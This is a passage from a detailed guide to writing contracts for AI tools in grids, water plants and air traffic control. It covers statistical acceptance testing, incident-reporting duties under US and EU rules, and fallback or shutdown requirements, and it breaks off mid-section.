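The formula treats every five-minute output as an independent case. In a control room, one bank of cloud or one broken sensor can affect dozens of outputs in a row. If errors tend to last most of a day, a 104-day test contains closer to 104 independent cases than 30,000. With no failures in 104 cases, the operator can only be confident that the tool fails on fewer than about 3% of days, or ten days a year. AEMO's eight weeks contain 16,128 five-minute periods but only 56 days.

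The conditions that matter most may not occur during the test. If a region has five severe storms a year, spread at random, about one in four 104-day tests will contain none. A supplier that can choose the start date can raise the chance of a storm-free test by starting in spring. To show that a tool fails in fewer than 10% of storms, the operator would need to observe 29 storms without a failure, which would take nearly six years.

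Updates can also restart the count. A supplier that replaces its model every three months would never complete a 104-day test on one version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. The operator can regain confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time.

Replaying past records can shorten the wait, since a computer that takes a tenth of a second per case could run 30,000 day-ahead forecasts in 50 minutes. But at one forecast a day, those would need 82 years of records, and even ten years ago the grid had far fewer solar panels. The operator can scale old solar output up to today's capacity, which helps the test reflect the effects of cloud and daylight but not changes in how people use electricity.

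### What no test can establish

Testing takes much longer for systems whose failure could kill people directly. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. On average, a tester would wait more than a million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

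Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this, because the frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures grew almost fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also show that if the buyer has no other evidence about a product, one that has run for a given time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again. A 90-day trial without failure is therefore a weak basis for a ten-year contract.

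Later standards have not removed the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability through statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends such testing at its most demanding level, while recognising this difficulty.

An operator shouldn't write "one failure in a billion" into the specification, because a supplier could sign it knowing that nobody could prove a breach by testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe a better approach from the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines never put the assumed failure rate of safety-critical software below one in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get the rest from separate safety mechanisms. A water utility can do the same by assuming that its dosing model will sometimes be badly wrong and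 fitting an independent limit on the dose.

### Rare conditions and costly errors

Since live testing will miss most rare events, the operator needs to assemble a test set of past cases. For a grid forecast, the set might include every severe storm in the operator's records, the days when large power stations failed, and a few events from neighbouring grids. If the tool handles thirty such cases without a failure, that would show it fails in fewer than about 10% of such events, provided the set is a fair sample of what the operator will face. The operator should withhold the set from bidders, as M-25-22 requires federal agencies to do with their test data.

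The choice of error measure also matters, because a product with a low average error can still be dangerous. For example, over 100 periods, forecast A might be wrong by 50 MW every time, while forecast B is wrong by 40 MW 99 times and by 1,000 MW once. B has the lower average error (49.6 MW against 50 MW), but its one large miss could exhaust the reserve. AEMO's second measure, root mean squared error, squares each error before averaging, so large misses count for more. On that measure, A scores 50 MW and B scores 108 MW.

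Squaring still treats errors in both directions alike, but their consequences often differ. If a solar forecast is too high, the grid may run short of power, whereas a forecast that is too low mostly wastes the operator's money on spare generation. In a waterworks, too much coagulant is expensive, and too little can let dirt through the filters. A contract could, for example, count each megawatt of shortfall three times or set separate limits for the two directions.

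A separate limit on bias, the average error with its sign, is also useful when the forecaster has something to gain from a skewed forecast. A small, consistent bias can pass a test of average error that ignores sign, if the forecast is otherwise good. WattClarity reports periods when some farms seemed to set their forecasts too high or too low to reduce their charges for keeping the grid's frequency steady.

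### Missing and corrupted data

On 19 August 2025, a data fault at one forecast supplier set the predicted output of many Australian wind and solar farms to zero at the same time. The farms kept generating, so the grid had more power than AEMO's software had planned for. WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* (2025) quotes AEMO's finding that frequency left its normal band at 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 hertz at 12:06, and reports that it stayed too high for about 25 minutes. The supplier then withdrew the faulty forecasts, and AEMO's own forecasts replaced them.

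AEMO could hardly have predicted this from its routine tests. It counts a forecast of zero as delivered if it arrives on time, and 25 minutes covers only five of the 1,428 periods in a week's assessment of a solar farm. AEMO also assesses each generating unit separately, although one supplier's fault can affect many of them together. WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* describes the missing output as "phantom" production, sizeable only because so many units were wrong at once.

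A buyer can test how the product handles faulty data in an afternoon. The buyer's engineers can use a copy of the system that is isolated from the live controls. They can cut a data feed, freeze it, delay it, set it to zero or change its units, first one feed at a time and then several together. The product passes if it warns staff and withholds its output within a stated time. A reading of zero is normal for a solar farm at midnight, so the product has to check whether each reading is plausible for the hour and consistent with readings from neighbouring sites.

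*In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) used a similar method at a water treatment plant. The researchers ran the plant normally and with deliberate faults, and recorded the sensor readings and control settings. They then replayed the recordings through a monitoring system to measure how well and how fast it detected the faults. A utility could keep such recordings and use them to test every later product and update.

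### What human examiners noticed

The UK air traffic control provider NATS recently tested software agents with part of the exam it gives trainee controllers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report putting two agents through three 30-minute simulated exercises. The developers could practise on about 30 other exercises but not on these. Instructors watched each run and wrote a report, and a certified assessor then graded each agent as satisfactory or unsatisfactory in four areas.

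One agent, Hawk, followed rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searched for efficient routes with an optimisation algorithm. Neither was a trained model, so the results provide little evidence about machine learning, but the same exam would work for any software that can issue instructions in the simulator.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
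|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades are the important result, because a test that only counted losses of separation would have found none. According to the assessor's comments, both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart. But controllers have to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, and the assessor noted six occasions when Hawk hadn't ensured this, plus one unsafe instruction. An operator that buys a recommendation tool should therefore count unsafe advice as a failure even when nothing went wrong afterwards.

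A buyer also needs to know how accurate the simulator is and how closely examiners agree. The study's researchers tested the simulator by replaying trainees' earlier exercises and comparing the simulated flight paths with the originals. They accepted errors of up to half the separation standard and checked by hand the aircraft that exceeded this, which were fewer than 8% in each exercise. To see whether examiners agreed, they had at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs. The average rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is far better than chance, but a supplier that narrowly failed could reasonably argue that another examiner would have passed it. A contract should therefore name several examiners and state how to combine their scores.

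Some of Hawk's improvement may be specific to the three test exercises, because its developers revised it after reading the examiners' comments and the August test seems to have used the same exercises. Ninety minutes of traffic is also very little evidence. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which describes the simulator, acknowledges that live use would require substantial further validation.

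There is less published evidence from grids. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, uses a tool called GridOptions that suggests how to reroute power around overloaded lines, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) reports that staff keep full control over what to do. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), simple strategies of this kind could cut congestion by 10% to 20%, but the tool covers only eight substations and is too slow for use during the day. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) presents a newer planning method, based on TenneT's practice, with results from one very congested day, and notes that this leaves out differences between seasons. One day is reasonable for trying out a method, but a buyer would need results from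 many more.

### Testing staff with the tool

The NATS exam tested the agents alone. Most control-room tools advise a person, and the person and the tool together can do worse than either would separately if the person accepts bad advice or wastes time checking good advice.

An operator can test whether staff catch an AI tool's mistakes by planting wrong recommendations among correct ones in simulated shifts. It records how many wrong ones staff reject, how long they take, and how many correct ones they turn down. The planted errors have to be rare, because staff who see a mistake every few minutes will check everything. Some shifts should run without the tool for comparison, since staff also make mistakes on their own. If staff catch all of 30 planted errors, the operator can be fairly confident that they would miss fewer than 10% of similar ones. They will probably miss some, so the operator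 should decide beforehand how many misses to accept.

The supplier will reasonably object to losing a payment because the operator's staff were careless, since the test result depends on training and workload as well as the product. Passing the test makes more sense as a condition for moving from limited service to full use than as a condition for payment, except where the fault lies in the display, such as a warning that staff couldn't see.

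### Retesting after an update

Updates to ordinary software can also cause serious problems. In August 2022, AEMO changed the software that calculates its instructions to generators. The new version required far more of certain backup services than existed, which pushed the prices of those services to or near the legal maximum in every region until AEMO reversed the change.

The amount of retesting should depend on what changed:

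- **Screen layout or reports.** Repeat the relevant parts of the factory test.
- **A retrained model or a new data source.** Repeat the replay and data-fault tests, then run the new version in shadow operation beside the old one.
- **A move from recommendations to automatic control.** Repeat the whole sequence, because staff will no longer screen the outputs.

Running the old and new versions side by side is more informative than testing the new one alone, because engineers can concentrate on the cases where the two disagree. But a short comparison can't establish reliability. GSA's clause for language models suggests 30 days for a major new version. If failures come in day-long episodes, 30 days without a failure only show that the new version fails on fewer than about 10% of days.

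AEMO is less strict about updates. It expects farms to have tested a new forecasting model before they submit it, but it assesses the farm's overall forecast rather than each model. A farm can therefore put a new model straight into use on the strength of the earlier model's record, until the weekly checks reflect the new model's performance. This is tolerable for one farm, but riskier for a forecast that covers a whole country.

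Withheld data also becomes less useful each time the supplier learns which cases its product failed, because it can adjust the model to pass them. The operator can slow this by reporting only the number of failures at first, and by adding each year's new storms and faults to the withheld data.

When a security patch can't wait for a retest, the operator can install it and treat the tool as if it were back in shadow operation until the tool passes. If a product keeps learning in service, the contract should require the supplier to freeze the model and release changes as updates.

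### A clause that works, and one that doesn't

The following clause is for a solar forecast that arrives every five minutes, bought by an operator that holds 600 MW of reserve against forecast errors. The figures are illustrative.

> 1. **Failure.** A failure is a forecast that overstates solar output by more than 600 MW, arrives late, or relies on a data feed that the product should have rejected under item 3. A day with one or more failures is a failure day.
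> 2. **Replay.** The operator shall run the product on 30 days of storms and equipment faults that the supplier has not seen. The product passes if there are no failure days.
> 3. **Data faults.** The operator shall cut, freeze, delay and set to zero the product's data feeds, one at a time and together. The product passes if it warns staff and withholds its forecast within five minutes each time.
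> 4. **Shadow operation.** The product shall run for 180 days in a row, including December to February. It passes if there is at most one failure day and its average error is no higher than that of the operator's existing forecast.
> 5. **Changes.** The supplier shall not change the product during these tests without the operator's consent. After any later change to the model, the product shall pass items 2 and 3 again and complete 30 days of shadow operation with no failure days before the new version enters service.
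> 6. **Evidence.** The operator's logs and metered output are the basis for deciding whether a failure occurred. Failures caused by the operator's own network do not count, but the operator shall add those days to the end of the test. The engineer named in Annex A shall settle disagreements within ten working days.
> 7. **Payment.** The final 30% of the price is due when the product has passed items 2 to 4. The supplier may attempt each item twice.

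The clause counts failures by day rather than by five-minute period, so a long spell of cloud produces one failure day instead of 40 failures. If a product has no more than one failure day in 180, the buyer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about ten days a year, assuming each day is independent. Allowing a second attempt weakens that confidence somewhat but helps attract bidders. The comparison of average errors in item 4 catches a product that is off by 590 MW every afternoon but never technically fails.

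Suppose the forecast overstates output by 700 MW on two days in January. The logs show two failure days, so the product has failed its first attempt at shadow operation and the last payment isn't due. The supplier could still argue that a fault in the operator's network caused one of the errors. The named engineer can answer that question, which concerns only one afternoon's data.

Now suppose the contract had only said:

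> The system shall provide state-of-the-art accuracy.

After the same two days, the supplier could cite a published benchmark on which its model ranked first, and the operator could cite a competitor's forecast that was right on both days. Both could be telling the truth, and the sentence doesn't say which measure counts, whose data to use, or whether the state of the art is judged at signing or at delivery. Each side would hire an expert, and an operator that withheld payment in the meantime would itself risk breaching the contract.

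In a European tender, the words would have caused trouble earlier, because the operator couldn't have awarded points for them without a way to verify the claim. They also set the wrong requirement, since the best forecast on the market could still miss by more than 600 MW and the operator would have to accept it.

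## Writing the incident reporting requirement

A product that passes every acceptance test can still fail in service, often in conditions the tests never included. The operator can learn from those failures only if somebody notices and reports them. The contract therefore has to define what counts as an incident and specify who must report it, to whom, and how quickly.

### What counts as an incident

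The narrowest definition of an incident covers only harm, such as an injury, a power cut or unsafe water. It produces few reports, and each one arrives too late to prevent the harm it describes. Wider definitions add near misses, wrong outputs that staff caught, and gradual drops in performance. They give earlier warning but create far more reports.

A tool that advises every five minutes produces about 105,000 outputs a year. If staff reject 2% of them, that is 2,100 rejections, or nearly six a day. Suppose 20 of the rejected outputs would have been dangerous. A definition of an incident limited to harm would miss all 20, because staff rejected them before they could cause any. But an engineer who received a report on every rejection would read about 105 reports for each dangerous output, and would probably stop reading them carefully.

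A narrow definition of a reportable incident can yield few or no reports, as it did in grid cybersecurity. According to FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), operators had no reportable incidents in 2015 or 2016, when the rule covered only incidents that had compromised or disrupted a task needed for reliability. FERC had the rule widened to include attempts, and its paperwork estimate allowed for 3,456 reports a year when it approved the new version in 2019. RTO Insider's *CIP-008-6* lists three attempted intrusions for 2024, and RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) reports one qualifying incident for 2025, the year with the fewest reports on record. Attackers may have reached few of these systems. But each operator also writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt, and strict criteria would reduce the number of reports.

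CISA's proposed reporting rule for all critical infrastructure has drawn the opposite complaint. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes concerns that the rule's definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports.

A contract can reduce both problems by sorting incidents into levels, with a different reporting duty for each:

| Level | Definition | Example for a voltage-control tool | Report |
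|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | A wrong or missing output contributed to injury, damage, loss of service or an emergency measure | Wrong settings trip a line and customers lose power | Immediately by phone, then in writing |
| 2. Near miss | A wrong or missing output could have caused Level 1 harm in conditions the operator can reasonably expect, even if staff caught it | Staff reject settings that would have damaged equipment on a hot day | Within 24 hours |
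| 3. Performance | Any other wrong output, or an average error above the agreed limit | Settings waste energy but keep voltages within limits | Monthly totals |

Level 2 depends on what could have happened, so a dangerous fault still counts if alert staff or mild weather prevented harm. The contract also has to define "wrong", because a rejected recommendation isn't necessarily a bad one. For a voltage tool, the contract could define an output as wrong if following it would take any substation outside a voltage range listed in an annex.

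### Reporting duties that already exist

Several laws and standards already require reports about infrastructure failures. Most apply to the operator, and few mention AI.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Supplier to the national market surveillance authority |
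| EU NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | An incident causes, or could cause, severe disruption to the service, or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Operator to the national cybersecurity authority or response team |
| CIP-008-6 (US grid) | A malicious act or suspicious event compromises a protected grid system, or is an attempt to | One hour after the operator identifies a compromise; the end of the next day for an attempt | Operator to the industry's information-sharing centre and CISA |
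| EOP-004 (US grid) | Listed events, such as large losses of power or control | 24 hours, or the end of the next business day if later | Operator to NERC and others named in its plan |
| DOE-417 (US grid) | Any of 27 listed events, including attacks and outages | One hour, six hours or about a day, depending on the event | Operator to the Department of Energy |
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident; 24 for a payment | Operator to CISA |
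| EU Regulation 376/2014 (aviation) | Listed occurrences that may pose a significant safety risk | 72 hours for staff, then 72 for the organisation | Staff to employer, and employer to the aviation authority |
| FAA occurrence reporting | Listed occurrences, such as a loss of separation | Set by FAA orders | Air traffic staff to the FAA |
| US accident notification rule | An aircraft accident or listed serious incident | Immediately | Aircraft operator to the National Transportation Safety Board |
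| US drinking water notices | A violation or emergency that could seriously harm health after short exposure | 24 hours | Utility to its customers and the state |

The revised security standards that FERC approved in March 2026 take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). FERC listed a new version of CIP-008 in that package, so CIP-008-6 should apply until then.

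The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) still has no final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, CIRCIA doesn't require operators to report anything, but grid operators must still send CISA the reports that CIP-008 requires.

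A supplier of grid or water AI probably has nothing to report under Article 73 until 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules for infrastructure now start. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the article a start date of 2 August 2026, but the article covers only high-risk systems.

Article 73's trigger for critical infrastructure is "serious and irreversible" disruption, which excludes most faults that staff can undo. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes it as significant disruption and omits the word "irreversible". The irreversibility condition fits poorly with one purpose of reporting in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which is to give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns. Reports made only after irreversible disruption can warn other operators, but they come too late for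 the first one affected.

An American grid operator can combine some reports. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE417 Form Instructions*, one filing can also satisfy CIP-008 or EOP-004 for most shared events, if the operator ticks the boxes that send it to the other recipients. But according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a utility may still have to report one cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

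### Forty minutes of wrong settings

Suppose a supplier updates a voltage-control tool at a private American grid operator. The tool recommends settings for generators and other equipment that raise or lower voltage, and staff have come to accept its recommendations. After the update, the settings it recommends are wrong. Voltages at several substations rise to 7% above normal. Staff notice after 40 minutes and restore the old settings. Nobody has attacked the system, and no customer loses power.

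CIP-008 doesn't apply, because the update was neither malicious nor suspicious. Staff might suspect an attack at first, but the one-hour deadline starts only when the operator determines that a compromise has occurred.

The case comes close to several triggers in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, the DOE-417 form:

- **Voltage off by 10% or more for at least 15 minutes in a grid emergency.** The fault lasted long enough, but the error was only 7%.
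- **Complete loss of monitoring or control for at least 30 minutes.** Staff could still see the grid and change its settings.
- **System-wide voltage reduction of at least 3%.** Voltages rose. Even if they had fallen, the form's glossary counts only intentional reductions made to keep the service running.
- **Cyber event that disrupts operations or could affect reliability.** The glossary requires unauthorised access, and the operator had authorised the update.

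EOP-004 has the same voltage and loss-of-control triggers, so it doesn't apply either. CIRCIA probably wouldn't apply even if its rule were in force, because the underlying statute defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority". The aviation and water rules are irrelevant here, and GSA's 72-hour and seven-day notices apply only to language models. No rule in the table requires the operator to report the incident to anyone, or the supplier to tell the operator's neighbours.

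The result could be different in Europe. NIS2's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the integrity of data or services, whether or not there was an attack. If the wrong settings could have caused severe disruption, the operator might have to send an early warning within 24 hours. Article 73 of the AI Act would not apply, because staff reversed the error. But other parts of the Act could apply if the tool were a high-risk system and the error happened after December 2027. Article 26 requires the operator to alert the supplier and the authority when it has reason to think a system presents a risk. Article 20 requires a supplier whose system breaches the Act to correct it and inform the operators that use it.

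### Do cyber and outage rules miss most AI malfunctions?

The American grid rules don't require operators to report a malfunction that is neither an attack nor large enough to cross a physical threshold. Most AI errors probably fall below that bar, since staff or reserves usually compensate for them. No one has counted these errors, partly because they don't have to be reported.

The outage rules apply whatever the cause, so they do cover an AI malfunction that cuts off enough customers. But the report may not show that AI was involved, because the DOE-417 form has boxes for causes such as weather, vandalism and operator action, but none for faulty software. To find the AI failures, an official would have to read the narratives filed under "other".

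Drinking-water notices also depend on the outcome. If a model recommends too little chlorine and staff correct it before unsafe water leaves the plant, the utility does not have to issue a notice. European aviation law covers malfunctions much better. Its list of reportable occurrences for air traffic services includes data processing failures and significantly misleading information from a support service, even when there is no attack or collision.

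The voltage case could also be reported without a contract clause. The operator could volunteer it to NERC's event analysis programme. *Event Analysis & Reporting*, a page from the regional grid body ReliabilityFirst, encourages operators to take part. NERC could also require operators to supply data on AI malfunctions under section 1600 of its rules of procedure, without writing a new standard. NERC and others suggested that route for cyber incidents in 2018, but FERC preferred a standard because it could review, audit and enforce one. A data request might suit AI better, because NERC could change the questions as products change.

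NERC can't make a supplier tell an American grid operator about a fault the supplier found elsewhere. At present, only the contract can require this.

### What makes people report

Aviation has decades of experience in getting people to report mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight descending towards Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

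The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before sharing reports. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, and it generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports.

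Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment, and they filed more than 900 in the first year. Several things changed at once, so the figures don't show how much each contributed, but it's hard to explain such a large rise by a sudden increase in mistakes.

EU Regulation 376/2014 gives aviation staff similar protection. An employer can't punish someone because of a report unless the person acted deliberately or showed a severe and obvious disregard for safety.

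These systems mainly protect individuals. Removing an engineer's name from a report may ease the engineer's fear of losing a job, but it doesn't address the supplier's fear of losing sales. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often something goes wrong. An operator shouldn't use it to compare two suppliers, because the more honest one could look worse.

### Drafting the clause

This clause is for the voltage-control tool. The deadlines are illustrative.

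> 1. **Levels.** Annex B defines Levels 1 to 3. If the parties disagree about an incident's level, the higher level applies until the investigation ends.
> 2. **Supplier to operator.** The supplier shall phone the control room within one hour of having reason to suspect a Level 1 or 2 fault in the operator's version of the product, wherever the fault was found.
> 3. **Operator to supplier.** The operator shall report Level 1 incidents immediately and Level 2 incidents within 24 hours, and send the relevant logs.
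> 4. **Regulators.** The operator may give incident information to any public authority without the supplier's consent. The supplier shall give the operator the facts it needs in time to meet its legal deadlines.
> 5. **Other customers.** Within 24 hours of confirming a Level 1 or 2 fault, the supplier shall warn every customer using the affected model. The warning shall describe the fault and any temporary precaution, but shall not name the operator.
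> 6. **Logs.** The product shall record its inputs, model version, outputs and the staff's response. The operator shall keep these records for 25 months, and the records of an incident until the parties have settled all questions about it. The supplier shall keep a copy of every model version it has put into service.
> 7. **Investigation.** The supplier shall send its first findings within 72 hours and a root-cause report within 30 days.
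> 8. **Protection.** Neither party shall punish anyone for an honest report. A report is not an admission of liability.

Under item 2, the reporting period starts when the supplier suspects a fault, because confirming one could take weeks. The deadline is only one hour because some DOE-417 reports are due within an hour of the incident, and notice the next day would be too late for those. A flow-down clause needs to require the supplier's subcontractors to report to the supplier just as quickly.

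The period in item 6 lets engineers compare an incident with the same season in both previous years. The AI Act requires operators to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, so an operator could comply and still delete one summer's records before the next summer. Storage is rarely an obstacle. At one megabyte per output, a tool that advises every five minutes would fill about 105 gigabytes a year. The operator should hold the logs itself, since the supplier may benefit if they are lost.

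Restoring the previous version ends the danger but can also destroy the evidence, so the supplier should save a copy of the faulty version first. Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires the supplier of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation.

For a root-cause report on a trained model, the operator can ask the supplier to reproduce the wrong output from the logs, identify what changed, explain why its own tests missed the fault, and show that the corrected version handles the same case. These requests are more achievable than explaining why the model produced a particular number, which the supplier may never be able to do.

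In the voltage case, the operator's staff would report a Level 2 incident within 24 hours. If the supplier had already seen the same fault at another utility that morning, item 2 would have required a phone call, which might have prevented the 40 minutes. The other customers would hear about the fault within a day of the supplier confirming it. The contract should charge the supplier for late notice, but not for reporting promptly.

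### Sharing with the supplier's other customers

In August 2025, a fault at an Australian forecast supplier affected many wind and solar farms at once. When operators use the same model, a near miss at one may be the only warning the others get.

Item 5 protects the supplier's other customers more than the operator that negotiates it. The operator benefits only if those customers have also agreed to let their incidents be shared, so buyers should ask for the same wording. Joint purchasing or an industry model contract would make that easier.

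Leaving out the operator's name may not hide its identity when a supplier has just four customers and one runs the only grid of its kind. The warning can describe the conditions in general terms, such as high solar output and low demand, without giving places or times. It should go only to customers, since details of an uncorrected fault could help an attacker.

Existing legal protection for sharing information probably doesn't cover plain malfunctions. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November 2026 to renew the federal law on sharing cybersecurity information for ten years. That law protects companies that share information about cyber threats and vulnerabilities. A model's failure in hot weather is neither, so the contract has to give companies permission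 to share information about it.

Suppliers also have a reason to describe their faults mildly. A neutral body could receive the reports and write the warnings, as NASA does for aviation. The electricity industry's information-sharing centre could do this, although it currently focuses on security.

### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers will worry that a prompt report becomes evidence against them. Item 8 helps between the two parties, but it can't bind an injured customer who sues, and a court might still order the supplier to hand over the report. Lawyers can reduce the risk by limiting the first notice to facts and leaving opinions about blame for later. Staying silent is also risky. If the same fault causes harm at a second utility, records showing that the supplier knew about the first incident would be far more damaging than a report.

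The trade-secrets objection is easier to answer, because an operator rarely needs the model's code or weights. It needs to know which outputs are unreliable, in what conditions and since which version. If investigators need the code or weights, an independent engineer can inspect them under a confidentiality agreement and report only the findings.

Public records laws may force public operators to release what a supplier sends them. The US Department of Energy's DOE-417 form offers a practical model for handling this. The department can publish the first part, which records basic facts such as the time, area and type of event. The narrative goes in a second part, which the department can withhold if an exemption applies. A contract can divide incident reports in the same way, and require the supplier to mark what it considers secret and the operator to check those marks against the law.

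## Writing the fallback requirement

While the supplier looks for the cause of an incident, the operator has to keep the water flowing or keep aircraft apart, so the operator needs a fallback mode that staff can start before anyone knows what went wrong. If the AI component is still running but giving wrong outputs, a person or an independent device has to switch it off.

### Choosing a fallback mode

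An operator has five basic options:

| Fallback mode | Suits | Poor choice for |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over to staff | Slow decisions that staff still practise, such as approving power station outages | Anything that needs correcting every few seconds |
| Switch to a conventional algorithm | Forecasts and continuous control, where people are too slow | Tasks that no conventional method does well |
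| Hold the last safe setting | Gaps of a few minutes in a steady process, such as pumping at night | Changing conditions, such as dosing during a rainstorm |
| Reduce the service | Work that staff can do safely but slowly, such as handling fewer flights | Demand that can't wait, such as a hospital's power |
| Shut down | Processes where a wrong output is worse than none and something else covers the gap, such as a water plant with full tanks | Air traffic control, because aircraft already in the air need instructions |

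Most systems need several fallbacks in sequence. If a coagulant dosing model fails, the plant could hold the last dose for ten minutes, then switch to a simple controller that sets the dose in proportion to the flow. Staff could then adjust the dose after testing samples of the incoming water. If a separate sensor detected cloudy water after the filters, the plant would shut down and the town would use stored water from its tanks. Each step needs a trigger and a time limit, or the plant could hold the last dose all night instead of for ten minutes.

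In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but give no figures for them. They also tell operators to include in their emergency procedures ways to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts should specify when staff can disable an AI feature, and leave that control with the operator. The agencies also suggest asking whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud.

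The operator can choose a threshold by replaying old data. Suppose a forecast's error would have exceeded a 400 MW limit 30 times last year and a 600 MW limit twice. The lower limit would cause many needless switches, and staff might start ignoring them. The higher limit is safe only if the grid can absorb an error that large.

### What the law already requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, staff must be able to override a high-risk system or bring it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define that state for each plant, so the contract should. For example, stopping a dosing pump while water keeps flowing is dangerous.

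In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) warn that poor screen design or time pressure can also make an override that a system formally provides useless in practice. They propose writing the override into the tender and checking it in acceptance tests with the people who will use it. Their proposal is conceptual, and they leave trying it out to later work.

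Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans only as one way to make a system robust, and doesn't require the supplier to provide such a plan. Neither article specifies how much water or power the operator must be able to deliver once the AI is off.

NERC's standard EOP-008, which covers the North American grid, is more concrete. It requires the organisations that balance the grid and run its transmission lines to plan for losing their main control centre. They must have backup functions fully working within two hours. Every year they must test the plan and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours.

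EOP-008 also requires that the main and backup functions not depend on each other. Two centres running the same software could probably meet that condition, although one bad input could stop both. The standard covers the loss of a control centre's functions, so it does little about a model that keeps running but gives wrong advice. Its structure of a time limit, a yearly test and a minimum running time is still worth copying for AI.

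Air traffic contingency plans start from a similar idea. The FAA grades an outage by how much service a facility can still provide, from "ATC Alert" to "ATC Zero", which means it can provide none. Neighbouring facilities can take over some of its airspace. This works after a fire at one centre, but not when a model that every centre uses fails. EU rules also require contingency plans, but let the provider decide how much traffic its fallback should handle.

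### Montana's deleted shutdown duty

Montana came close to requiring a fallback mode. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced in January, covered critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part. It would have required anyone using the AI to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review that plan every year.

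The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, then requested an amendment. The amended version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) replaces "shutdown capabilities" with "a risk management policy". The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*, which still lists it under a title about "requiring shutdowns". That title could mislead someone who looks up the law by name.

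The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), has no shutdown or fallback requirement. It applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. It excludes AI that performs a preparatory task, which might exempt AI that forecasts demand. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure Controlled By Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), the user writes the policy after putting the AI into service and has no deadline for doing so. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

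The rest of the Act limits government restrictions on the private use of computers. A Montana city can probably still demand an off switch for its own dosing system, because it is deciding how to run its own plant. A city or state rule requiring private utilities to have the same switch might have to meet the Act's strict test for restrictions. The original bill named the ability to shut down AI as an interest that could justify a restriction, but the final Act names only a risk management policy. The Act's list of interests isn't exhaustive, so a shutdown rule might still pass.

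Two other states have considered similar bills:

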